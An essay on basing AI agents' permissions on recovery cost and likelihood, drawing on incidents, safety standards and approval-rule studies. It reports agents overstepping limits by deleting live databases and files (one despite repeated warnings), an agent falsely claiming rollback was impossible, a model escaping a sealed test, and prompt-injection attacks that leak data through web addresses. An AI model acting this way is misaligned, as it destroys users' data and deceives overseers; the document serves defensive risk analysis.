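In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service where an AI agent writes the code, to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software companies. The agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters not to change the code. SaaStr had also not realised that the app's test and live versions shared one database.

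The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback was impossible. In a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but his own post is better evidence. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, also described a rollback that covered database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost despite a working rollback. It is therefore not safe to base an agent's permissions on its own estimate of how hard recovery will be.

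Replit has since given each app separate test and live databases, and its agent works only on the test one by default.

The other case dates from July 2026 and, like the deletion of the 48,218 files, rests on one developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands freely. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the agent used "migrate diff", a command in the database tool Prisma. The command works with a disposable "shadow" database that Prisma empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead.

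Within ten minutes, the reset had affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the files Prisma used to rebuild the database were out of date. Backups and other sources supplied much of the missing data, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site. Whether Prisma's "diff" command was destructive depended on the address the agent supplied, and a reviewer who classified commands by name might well have listed it as read-only.

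All four agents had permission to change a test copy, but they could also reach live data. A rule such as "the agent may delete test databases" is safe only if the agent's credentials can't reach any other database.

### Damage in seconds, recovery in days

The loss of a Swedish television season may not have involved AI. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, in which unnamed sources said that a production company had let an AI agent into the server holding the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted all of it. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error and a failed backup were to blame and that no AI was involved.

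The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, writes that they had to re-edit every episode and that the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeats *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work. Recovery takes just as long whether a person or an agent deleted the files, so the case still helps us judge what an agent with access to such a server could do.

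The table compares the five incidents:

| Incident | Authority held | Time to do the damage | Time to recover | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account, found in an unrelated file | 9 seconds, according to Crane | More than 30 hours and at most about 5 days | No lost data, according to Railway; a day of missing bookings and manual work |
| Replit, July 2025 | Access to one database used for both testing and live data | Not reported | Apparently about a day or less | No lasting data loss reported |
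| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 (one developer's account) | Direct access to the live database and freedom to run commands | 10 minutes | Not reported | Some content that backups didn't cover |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 (one developer's account) | Freedom to write and run scripts on the developer's computer | 103 seconds | Not reported | Any work with no copy elsewhere, and Git history |
| Television season, October 2026 (*Aftonbladet*'s sources blame an agent; TV4 denies it) | Access to the server with the finished edit, if an agent was involved | Not reported | Weeks or months of editing | The original edit and a missed premiere |

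At PocketOS, recovery took at least 12,000 times as long as the deletion. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, which is fast for a person, but the deletion was already complete.

Similar reports are easy to find. A few days after the Replit deletion, the blogger Vanlightly came across a case where Google's Gemini CLI had deleted a user's files. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases where AI agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security software, including a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its count also can't be converted to a failure rate without knowing how many agents ran without trouble, and it excludes the damage that hostile text from attackers can cause.

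### How bad a case to consider

It is always possible to imagine a worse case than the worst one found so far. The agent might discover a key that nobody knew about, persuade an employee to hand over a password, or escape its sandbox through an unknown flaw. If all such sequences of events count, W is infinite for almost any agent that can run code, and the recovery rule would permit almost nothing unsupervised.

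Hard caps answer part of this objection because they limit the total damage without anyone having to imagine how it might happen. With a £500 daily cap on refunds and a weekly check of the accounts, the shop's agent can wrongly refund at most £3,500 between checks, as long as it can't change the cap.

Caps can also interfere with ordinary work. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped the September script within its first second, but the job also required clearing the 7,332 files of the old mirror, which would have taken three days under that limit. An organisation has to test its caps on data it can do without. One developer lost a home directory during a test of this kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

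Separate credentials for backups limit the damage an agent can do by deleting data. If a backup service copies a database every night to an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, the company can restore the previous night's copy whatever the agent deletes. It loses at most a day's data and the time needed to restore the rest. The backup service should fetch the data itself. If the agent's computer sent the copies, it would need a key to the backup account, and the agent could find that key. The service also has to keep old copies for longer than people take to notice a mistake, or damaged copies will replace the good ones. This costs money for storage and takes staff time, and it doesn't help if the backup doesn't work, as TV4 discovered.

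For the remaining cases, an organisation can borrow the "severe but plausible" standard that British banks use to test their recovery plans. Its list of scenarios for an agent might include every sequence of actions that uses credentials the agent holds or can find, in any order and up to the caps, whether the agent or a stranger chooses the actions. The list might also assume that one backup fails, but leave out sequences that require an unknown flaw in the sandbox or the loss of two independent backups at once. The organisation should write the list before it considers any permission, because otherwise people can drop an inconvenient scenario to get a useful agent approved.

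Deciding what is plausible reintroduces a rough judgement about likelihood, as it does for the banks, and that judgement can become outdated. For example, an organisation might have left sandbox escapes off its list before a Claude model reached the open internet during a test that was meant to be sealed.

The list also can't cover credentials whose powers nobody knows. PocketOS's staff would not have listed deleting their database, because they thought the token only managed web domains. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens, which the user approves in a browser, so no key is left on the disk for them to find. That removes one source of unknown credentials, but a company still has to search for the others.

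Caps and backups do little about disclosure. A limit of one email a day still lets the office agent send out the payroll file, and a backup only ensures that the office keeps its own copy. The office therefore has to restrict the agent's access to the file or approve its emails.

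## The argument for leaving likelihood out

Restricting an agent's access and approving its emails both cost time and money. An office whose agent leaks the payroll file once in 100,000 emails might reasonably ask whether such a rare mistake justifies the trouble. The argument for restricting the agent anyway, without regard to how rare the mistake is, has four premises:

1. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of a rare harmful action well enough to rely on it.
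2. An organisation can measure recovery cost before anything goes wrong.
3. An agent that acts often enough turns a small chance into an actual event.
4. A loss that nobody can repair also removes choices the organisation would have had later.

If all four are true, an agent's permissions should depend on the recovery cost of the worst permitted action, whatever its likelihood.

### How much a clean record proves

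Suppose the office has the agent write 10,000 test emails, checks them all and finds no leak. If p is the chance of a leak per email and the emails are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of emails. The highest p that would still give a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 clean emails, the office can be 95% confident only that the leak rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000, and an agent with the true rate would pass the same trial about 90% of the time.

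Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean emails, or more than 16 years at 50 a day. Checking the office's limit P of one error in 1,000 takes only 3,000 clean emails, which the agent sends in 60 days. But an agent that only just meets this limit could leak the file every 20 days.

Engineers faced the same difficulty with software for aircraft and railways. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer with no other knowledge should conclude from a test without failures. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

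t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 10% chance of lasting another year. Anyone much more confident than this must have had good reasons before the test began.

Such predictions also hold only while the program's inputs resemble those in the test. An agent's inputs change whenever the company adds a tool or customers ask for something new. An agent's record with honest emails is a poor guide to the danger when a stranger's hidden instructions determine what the agent does.

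A new model raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it hasn't. A company that changes its agent's model therefore has to start counting failure-free time again from zero. The developer's earlier successes help only a little. If the developer's last n models all met the required standard, and the observer has no other information, the next model has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After five successes, that is 6/7, or about 86%.

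Companies have much longer records than 10,000 emails. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls in one study. If somebody had checked a million calls for a particular kind of harm and found none, the rate would be below about 3 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini accept that statistics from many copies in use have shown some complex products to be extremely reliable. The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, also thinks manufacturers can make useful estimates from tests, user feedback and logs. It suggests that well-built, thoroughly tested new software fails in at most one use in 100, and that software with a good record in service fails at least ten times less often.

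Logs can show how often common errors happen. After ten days the office will have about 100 misfiled invoices out of 2,000, which puts the error rate between roughly 4% and 6%. Logs are less helpful for rare errors. An incident log includes only harm that somebody noticed, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice its model's false tip to the police. A rate pooled over thousands of companies may also be wrong for an office whose agent has unusual access. An estimate of one failure in 1,000 uses is far too coarse to show whether the payroll file will leak this year.

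The premise is therefore true of rare errors and of attacks, but false of errors that happen every day.

### What safety standards assume about software

Makers of medical devices have no record from real use when they seek approval for a new product. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, dealt with this by requiring them to assume a 100% chance of malfunction wherever a malfunction could cause a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, the standard's reason was that experts had not agreed on how to estimate the chance with traditional statistics. Under the 2015 version, the probability of a software failure still "shall be assumed to be 1", but only when assigning software to a safety class. A second edition was still in draft in July 2026.

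The IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment with the current rules, defines three classes by the worst case:

- Class A: the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or safeguards outside the software keep the risk acceptable.
- Class B: the risk is unacceptable despite those safeguards, but the possible harm is at most a non-serious injury.
- Class C: the risk is unacceptable despite those safeguards, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

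A program that sets the dose on a drug pump belongs in class C if an overdose could kill, however carefully its developers wrote it. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical valve that limits the flow to a safe rate, the program may move to a lower class. A spending cap enforced by a payment system limits an agent in the same way. A manufacturer that treats several pieces of software as a group normally has to meet the requirements for the one in the highest class. The recovery rule similarly judges a permission scope by its worst action.

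A manufacturer that assumes its software is certain to fail can still include in its assessment the chance that someone catches the mistake. If a program displays the wrong medicine, for example, a nurse may notice before giving it. The recovery rule likewise treats the mistake and the recovery separately.

Other guidance follows similar reasoning. BSI's *Medical device software*, a summary of a companion report to the standard, recommends judging most risks from software faults by the severity of the harm alone. It notes that software doesn't wear out and fail at random as a machine part does. A presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, quotes a military handbook on fault trees, diagrams of how separate failures combine to cause an accident. The handbook sets the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure.

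The 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Defense Department's safety standard, assesses software by the severity of a possible accident and the amount of control the software has. It uses control instead of probability because, it states, the probability that a software function will fail is difficult to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". In the highest category of control, the software acts before anyone or anything can safely intervene. In the next category, an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene.

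Suppose a program controls a cooling plant and a mistake could destroy $2 million of equipment. If nothing can intervene in time, the developers have to analyse the program's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If an independent mechanism has time to shut the plant down, they can skip the code analysis. Measured by the time available to intervene, an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds has more control than one whose deletions take effect after 48 hours, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

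The current version of the standard is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, from the defence procurement guide AcqNotes, safety assessments under the standard must cover hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomy.

These standards support the premise about rare errors, but they don't support leaving likelihood out altogether. Both use the worst case mainly to determine how thoroughly developers must check their software, whereas the recovery rule uses it to determine what an agent may do. *MIL-STD-882E* also rates hazards in general by both severity and probability, and recommends measured rates over verbal estimates when representative data exist.

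Agents also differ from the software these standards were written for. An ordinary program with a bug usually fails every time it receives the input that triggers the bug. A language model can answer the same request correctly 99 times and wrongly once, so testers can repeat a request to measure how often the model gets it wrong. But repeating it can't show how the model will handle requests that nobody thought to try.

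### Whether recovery cost is easier to know

A company can find out how long its database takes to restore by deleting a copy and timing the repair, without waiting for an agent to delete the original. In *Remediation*, the blogger Vanlightly suggests asking before deployment what damage an agent's tools and permissions could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who or what should carry out the repair. A company can answer these questions without knowing the agent's error rate.

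But recovery estimates can also be wrong. Atlassian had good backups and still took up to two weeks to restore its customers' sites. In the tests by Waghmare and Sufi, a standard undo command in Git restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge.

Vanlightly describes how Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files during a task that sounds harmless, renaming a folder and moving its contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It moved each file to the missing subfolder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it looked for the files in that subfolder. Someone estimating the recovery time for moving files would probably have said a few seconds.

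The rule of three applies to recovery drills too. To show that fewer than 1% of restorations fail, a company needs about 300 successful drills in a row, which is more than most companies would ever run. A company may therefore know less about its worst recoveries than about its agent's everyday mistakes.

A failed recovery matters only after a harmful action, but the recovery rule can't rely on harmful actions being rare, because it is supposed to do without the agent's error rate. If an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks and one restoration in 100 fails, the data is permanently lost once in a million tasks, assuming the two failures are independent. They aren't independent if the agent's credentials can delete the backup.

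A company can improve its recovery directly. If a drill reveals a corrupt backup, staff can replace it the same day. They can also add a second copy with another provider. Twenty successful drills can't rule out a failure rate of up to 14%, but if two copies each fail that often and independently, both fail only about 2% of the time. Testers can also deliberately provoke an agent, but they can't know whether they have found the request a future attacker will use.

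A company has much less control over recovery when it depends on outsiders. Citibank couldn't rehearse asking a group of lenders to return $500 million. In such cases the company should assume that the money won't come back. This may overstate the recovery cost, but it avoids having to estimate how generous the recipients will be. The premise holds best for systems that the company controls and has practised restoring, and for actions that clearly have no remedy.

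### Small chances at high volume

An agent that makes one harmful error in 100,000 actions seems safe. If it takes 10,000 actions a day, however, the chance of at least one error each day is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

Over 30 days, the chance is 95%. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example from aviation, where a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at a rate of one per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

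This calculation uses likelihood, so it is hardly a reason to leave likelihood out. It shows that an organisation should set its limit P per year, not per action. The office with 50 emails a day has about a 17% chance of a payroll leak in a year, and it can decide whether that is acceptable. High volume doesn't make every small chance important. With an error rate of one in a billion, 10,000 actions a day give a yearly chance of an error of only 0.4%.

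High volume weakens the case for giving an agent more freedom as it becomes more reliable. A company that switches to an agent ten times as reliable may give it ten times as much work, which would leave the number of errors unchanged.

The 9.5% figure also depends on errors being independent, but copies of the same model may all misread the same instruction on the same day. If the average rate stayed at one error in 100,000 actions but errors arrived in batches of 100, the daily chance of any errors would fall to about 0.1%, or one day in 1,000 instead of one in ten. The company would then have to repair 100 errors together, which may take far longer than repairing them one at a time, so a lower likelihood of error can come with a worse recovery.

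### What an irrecoverable loss takes away

Two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently identified a drawback of irreversible decisions that ordinary calculations leave out. A government that builds on a wild valley can't restore it, even if it later learns that the valley was worth more than the buildings. If it waits, it can use what it learns to decide whether to build. This extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value.

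Suppose an agent has to decide whether to delete an archive. Storage costs £60 a year. There is a 10% chance that the company will need the archive in the second year, when it would be worth £1,000, and the company will know by the end of the first year. The possible results are:

| Choice | Archive needed (10%) | Archive not needed (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it now | £0 | £0 | £0 |
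| Commit now to keeping it for two years | £880 | −£120 | −£20 |
| Keep it for a year, then decide | £880 | −£60 | £34 |

An agent that compares only the first two choices deletes the archive, because keeping it for two years loses £20 on average. But the company could keep the archive for one year and then delete it if it isn't needed, which gains £34 on average. The quasi-option value is the £54 difference, or 90% of the second year's £60, because there is a 90% chance of saving that money.

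The example gives a good reason to prefer a reversible action, but the reason still depends on likelihood. If the chance of needing the archive falls below about 6.4%, deleting it now is better even after counting the option to wait. Waiting also has no quasi-option value if the company won't learn anything in the meantime. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a law firm's agent misses the deadline for an appeal while waiting for approval to file it.

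Some losses are so large that they end an organisation's ability to make its own decisions. Knight Capital lost its independence within a year because of 45 minutes of unwanted trades. A firm that doesn't survive a loss can't offset it with later gains, so a limit on the worst case makes sense for such losses even when the average result is good. For an archive that costs £60 a year to store, the quasi-option value can go into the calculation of expected cost.

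### Five actions under both rules

The office's two limits give different answers for many ordinary tasks. Its likelihood limit P is one error in 1,000 actions, and its recovery limit K is one hour with no lasting loss. The table assumes that errors happen one at a time and that the agent works every day of the year:

| Action | Times a day | Error rate | Recovery per error | Recovery hours a year | Likelihood rule | Recovery rule |
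|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text on the website | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 15 minutes | 0.9 | Unsupervised | Unsupervised |
| File invoices | 200 | 1 in 20 | 5 minutes | 304 | Approval | Unsupervised |
| Update customer records in bulk | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 hours | 11 | Unsupervised | Approval |
| Send emails, with access to the payroll file | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | Impossible | No figure | Unsupervised | Approval |
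| Pay suppliers by wire | 2 | 1 in 500 | Not assured | No figure | Approval | Approval |

The recovery rule lets the agent file invoices but requires approval for bulk updates, even though correcting the invoices takes 304 hours a year and restoring the records takes an average of 11. If only hours of work mattered, the invoices would be the bigger problem.

Approval takes time too. If C is the cost of recovering from one error and h is the cost of checking one action, checking is worthwhile on average when

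p × C > h

provided that the check catches every error. For invoices, p × C is one-twentieth of five minutes, or 15 seconds. If a clerk needs 30 seconds to check an invoice, it is cheaper to correct the errors afterwards. For bulk updates, p × C is 30 hours divided by 10,000, or about 11 seconds, while a proper check might take two minutes. By this calculation, the agent should do both jobs unsupervised.

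The office doesn't need to know the error rate exactly. If it knows only that 10,000 bulk updates went well, the rule of three gives a rate of at most 3 in 10,000. That raises p × C to 32 seconds, still less than two minutes. A check would be worthwhile only if the interruption did the office much more harm than the loss of 30 hours of work, for example by driving away customers.

Expected cost is the right guide when an organisation has a reasonable upper bound on the error rate, can put a price on each error, and could afford the worst one. The invoices meet all three conditions. The bulk updates may also meet them, in which case a one-hour limit is too strict.

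For the payroll emails, if reading each one takes 30 seconds and staff time costs £30 an hour, approvals pay for themselves only if a leak costs more than £25,000. The office could compare that figure with its likely legal bills, but the people whose salaries leaked would bear much of the harm, and they had no say in the comparison. The office can also protect the payroll file without reading every email. Most emails don't need the file, so the office can remove the agent's access to it at almost no cost, and then it doesn't have to put a value on a leak.

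### When worst-case reasoning forbids too much

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) that people who plan for the worst outcome tend to treat it as certain and neglect the benefits they give up. They also demand proof that a disaster is impossible, which nobody can provide. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule forbidding any action with a possible catastrophic result gives no guidance, because doing nothing can also end in catastrophe.

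A strict limit on the worst case can forbid using an agent either with or without supervision. If an agent that reorders a hospital's medicines works unsupervised, the worst case might be a large wrong order that leaves a ward without a vital drug. If a pharmacist has to approve each order, the worst case might be an urgent order that waits all weekend, with the same result. Since the limit forbids both arrangements, the hospital has to ask which failure is more likely or find a third arrangement, such as requiring approval only for unusual quantities.

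If applied to people, the strict rule would also stop them from doing their jobs. A payroll clerk can email the salary file to an outsider, and the disclosure would be as permanent as one made by an agent. Offices accept this risk because clerks rarely do it, so they already grant some permissions on the basis of likelihood. Two differences justify a stricter rule for agents. An agent can repeat an error hundreds of times before anyone notices, and a stranger who finds a sentence that misleads one copy of a model can use it on every other copy. But neither difference applies to all actions, and a limit of two payments a day, for example, largely removes the difference in speed.

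Two features of the recovery rule weaken the objection. An organisation considers only the plausible scenarios on its list, so nobody has to prove that a disaster is impossible. And when a scope fails the test, the organisation can often remove one dangerous permission and keep the rest, as the office did with the payroll file. The objection remains strong when the task depends on the dangerous permission, as it does for an agent that pays suppliers and so must be able to move money.

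### Harm before recovery ends

A duplicate thank-you email to a supplier is as hard to take back as an email with the payroll file attached, but it does no harm, and hardly any office would want a person to approve it. In the terms used here, the duplicate isn't irreversible, because the result is acceptable. But someone has to decide that, and the decision is a judgement about severity, which can't be made by measuring recovery time.

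The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a hospital's agent restarts the server that carries alarms from the heart monitors on a ward. Staff restore it in 50 minutes, within a one-hour limit, with no data lost. If a patient's heart stops during that time and nobody hears an alarm, the patient may die before the server is back.

Time to recover has to be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to become permanent. If an agent switches off a freezer in which vaccines stay cold for another four hours, the hospital saves them only if

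t(notice) + t(decide) + t(restore) < 4 hours

Switching the vaccine freezer back on takes a minute. If it went off on a Tuesday morning, somebody would probably notice in time, but if it went off on a Friday night, the vaccines might be warm until Monday. A bank's impact tolerance for each service accounts for this, but a single K for every system in an organisation doesn't.

Ranking failures by duration can also get their order of danger wrong. For air traffic control, Littlewood and Strigini think rare long outages are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, and less dangerous than some kinds of wrong output. A controller knows not to trust a blank screen, but may not know that a displayed position is wrong.

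*MIL-STD-882E* treats reversibility as one part of severity. Its most serious category includes death, permanent total disability, losses of at least $10 million and significant, irreversible environmental damage. The same environmental damage, if reversible, belongs one category lower, which is still not minor.

### A rule that keeps some likelihood

A defensible rule needs two tests, one for harm and one for recovery cost. Let S(a) be the harm that people suffer from a sequence of actions a before recovery is complete, and let M be the most harm the organisation will accept. As before, C(a) is the recovery cost, including the residue, and K is the limit on that cost.

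1. For every plausible sequence within the agent's permission scope, C(a) ≤ K and S(a) ≤ M. If a sequence fails, the organisation removes a permission that the sequence needs or has a person approve the action, however reliable the agent is.
2. For each action that remains, p⁺ × (C(a) + S(a)) ≤ h, where p⁺ is the highest error rate consistent with the agent's record and h is the cost of checking the action. If an action fails, a person checks it.

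The first test can have separate limits for time, money, lost data and injury, while the second requires the recovery cost, the harm and the check to be measured in a common unit, such as pounds.

Likelihood now has a smaller role. If a sequence fails the first test, a good record can't make up for it, though an agent can lose a permission under the second test because of a bad record. Somebody also has to judge which sequences are plausible and how often a recovery fails. These judgements are rough, but the claim that a stolen password is plausible is much easier to defend than the claim that a leak will happen once in 100,000 emails.

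The office's agent can correct the website and file invoices unsupervised because errors in that work cost less than checking for them would. It can also send ordinary emails unsupervised once it has lost access to the payroll file and anything else the office couldn't tolerate having disclosed. A person approves wire transfers. The duplicate thank-you note passes both tests. Restarting the alarm server fails the first because S(a) includes a death, even though recovery takes only 50 minutes.

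Bulk updates still fail because their 30-hour recovery exceeds K. If the office could tolerate a 30-hour interruption, it set K too low and should raise it for every agent and employee who can cause an interruption that long. Otherwise, it can spend two minutes checking each update or find a way to restore the records within an hour.

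## Permission rules built on recovery time

Canada's federal government already uses reversibility, among other things, to decide when a person must be involved in an automated decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019. It applies to systems that make or support official decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, and sorts them into four levels:

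| Level | Impact | Reversibility | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | "Reversible and brief" | The system may |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | "Irreversible and perpetual" | A person |

These levels come from the 2023 version, which the government has since amended. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the same reversibility scale and the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that departments record every case where a person overrides the system. According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy guide, systems from before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply, and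 human intervention is still mandatory only at Level III and above.

Reversibility is only one of the factors that determine a system's level. Departments score their own systems with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Twenty of them, worth 52 points, cover impact, and only some of those ask how long a decision lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. A system with the highest score for impact and zero for everything else would get 31%, which is Level II. Few real systems would score zero elsewhere, but the scoring doesn't guarantee that a person will make every irreversible decision. Departments also have to choose the lowest score for any question they can't answer, so an unknown recovery time counts as a short one.

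Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which face stricter requirements. The Commission must consider, among other criteria, how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. This exception would cover the hospital's alarm server, however quickly staff can restore it. The Commission must also consider how severe the harm could be and whether there are concerns about its likelihood.

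Both of these rules classify whole systems or uses, while Singapore's guidance deals with the actions of agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the range of its actions and its autonomy. It recommends human approval at significant points, including "high-stakes or irreversible actions" such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. It also acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. An organisation that follows this advice still has to decide which of its agent's tool calls count as irreversible.

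### Five classes of tool call

For this, an organisation can use the classes R0 to R4 from Waghmare and Sufi, who also suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. The last column shows how the 536 MCP tools in their registry divide among the classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | The agent acts | 333 |
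| R1, restorable | Restoring a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | The agent acts, then notifies someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | The agent asks, or uses a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent asks each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | The agent never acts alone | 115 |

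A tool that nobody has classified normally counts as R4, which is the reverse of the Canadian instruction to choose the lowest score.

The classes describe the kind of recovery, not how long it takes. A database that takes 30 hours to restore can be in R1 if its owner has a complete copy and the authority to restore it. A change that an administrator can reverse in five minutes is in R3 if the agent's user can't reverse it alone. An organisation with a four-hour limit on recovery would want stricter rules for the first case than for the second, which is the opposite of what the classes imply, so it needs measured times as well as classes.

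MCP's labels are an easier source of classes, since many tools already have them. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for the 481 tools where they could compare the result with the registry's class. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The labels gave a stricter class for 85 and a milder one for 33. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had labels that translated to "no effect". MCP's labels can't express compensation, so all 13 compensable tools in the comparison got the wrong class by the registry's standard.

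The registry's draft classes may be wrong too. In Sufi's review, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched them. An AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review is not an independent check. The disagreement is most worrying for R1, the only class in which an agent may change something without asking or using a budget. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools that the draft put in R1 to stricter classes. The draft and the review rested on different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Who can see or reverse a change depends on where a company uses the tool, so a company can't safely take an R1 rating from a public list without testing the recovery itself.

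### Testing the classes on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also compared several approval rules on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks, in which agents did simulated jobs such as banking, travel booking and customer service. All the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The testers had planted a malicious instruction in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 were ordinary tasks. Waghmare and Sufi used the recorded tool calls to work out where each rule would have required the agent to stop and ask a person.

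The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. The table shows how many of these 29 actions each rule would have sent for approval:

| Rule | Attack actions sent for approval, out of 29 | Approvals in the 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
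| Ask according to class, with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treat opening a web page as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

Once the agent has read any data, the session guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an allow-list. This includes opening a web page, because an agent can hide a customer's details in the address it requests. All 11 additional attack actions were caught because of this assumption, and without it the classes did no better than asking about every change.

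The guard required nine more approvals than the simpler rule overall, and the same number in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks that the agents had completed successfully would have finished without an approval prompt. One reason is that the comparison did not include budgets, so every compensable action, such as a refund, needed approval.

The comparison doesn't measure harm either. Nobody saw or answered the prompts, and the recorded runs continued as if nothing had stopped them. A person might have approved some of the 29 attack actions, and a refusal might have led the agent to try something else.

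### Why the number of approvals matters

In the retail tasks, the guard prompted a person for approval about 1.7 times per task. At that rate, a support desk with 300 tasks a day would get about 510 prompts, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each would need four and a quarter hours a day to answer them.

The person may also stop reading the prompts properly. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine. But a reviewer who gets 510 prompts a day and accepts 97% of them refuses only about 15. If one request in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the reviewer has to spot one about every two days among roughly a thousand others. People can also turn the prompts off, as many Claude Code users do.

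The important figure is how many harmful requests reviewers refuse, which an acceptance rate doesn't show. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A reviewer who approves a long email in two seconds has almost certainly not read it. An organisation can learn more by adding deliberately wrong requests to the queue and making sure that none of them takes effect. If the reviewer catches six out of ten, approval lets 40% of bad requests through. That may be good enough for a £40 refund but not for the payroll file.

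An organisation therefore has good reason to save approvals for the few actions where a person can prevent a permanent loss. Actions with a quick, tested recovery don't need approval, and if the agent's work never requires a dangerous action, blocking that action is safer than asking for approval. But blocking too much can also stop the agent from doing its job. For example, POLAR blocked returns that customers had requested, which lowered the agents' scores.

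### A support agent with eight actions

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples wants its agent to handle 300 support tickets a day. The shop sets its limits before it considers any particular action. Recovery may take at most four hours, a day's mistakes may cost at most £500, the shop may not lose any customer data, and no customer's details may reach anyone else. Because the shop sells coats, it doesn't expect a mistake to hurt anyone before the shop repairs it.

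The agent works only while staff are present. Every hour, an automatic report lists changes that look wrong, and a clerk reads it, so noticing takes up to 60 minutes. To measure the rest, staff plant mistakes in a test copy of the shop's systems without warning the clerk. They time 20 repairs for each kind of mistake that they can repair, and the shop uses the slowest:

| Action | Undo window | Slowest recovery, including an hour to notice | Residue | Decision |
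|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer's order | Not needed | None | None | Runs freely |
| Send a standard reply | None | 1 hour 15 minutes | What the customer believed until the correction | Runs freely |
| Merge duplicate customer records | 30 days | 2 hours 30 minutes | None | Runs freely |
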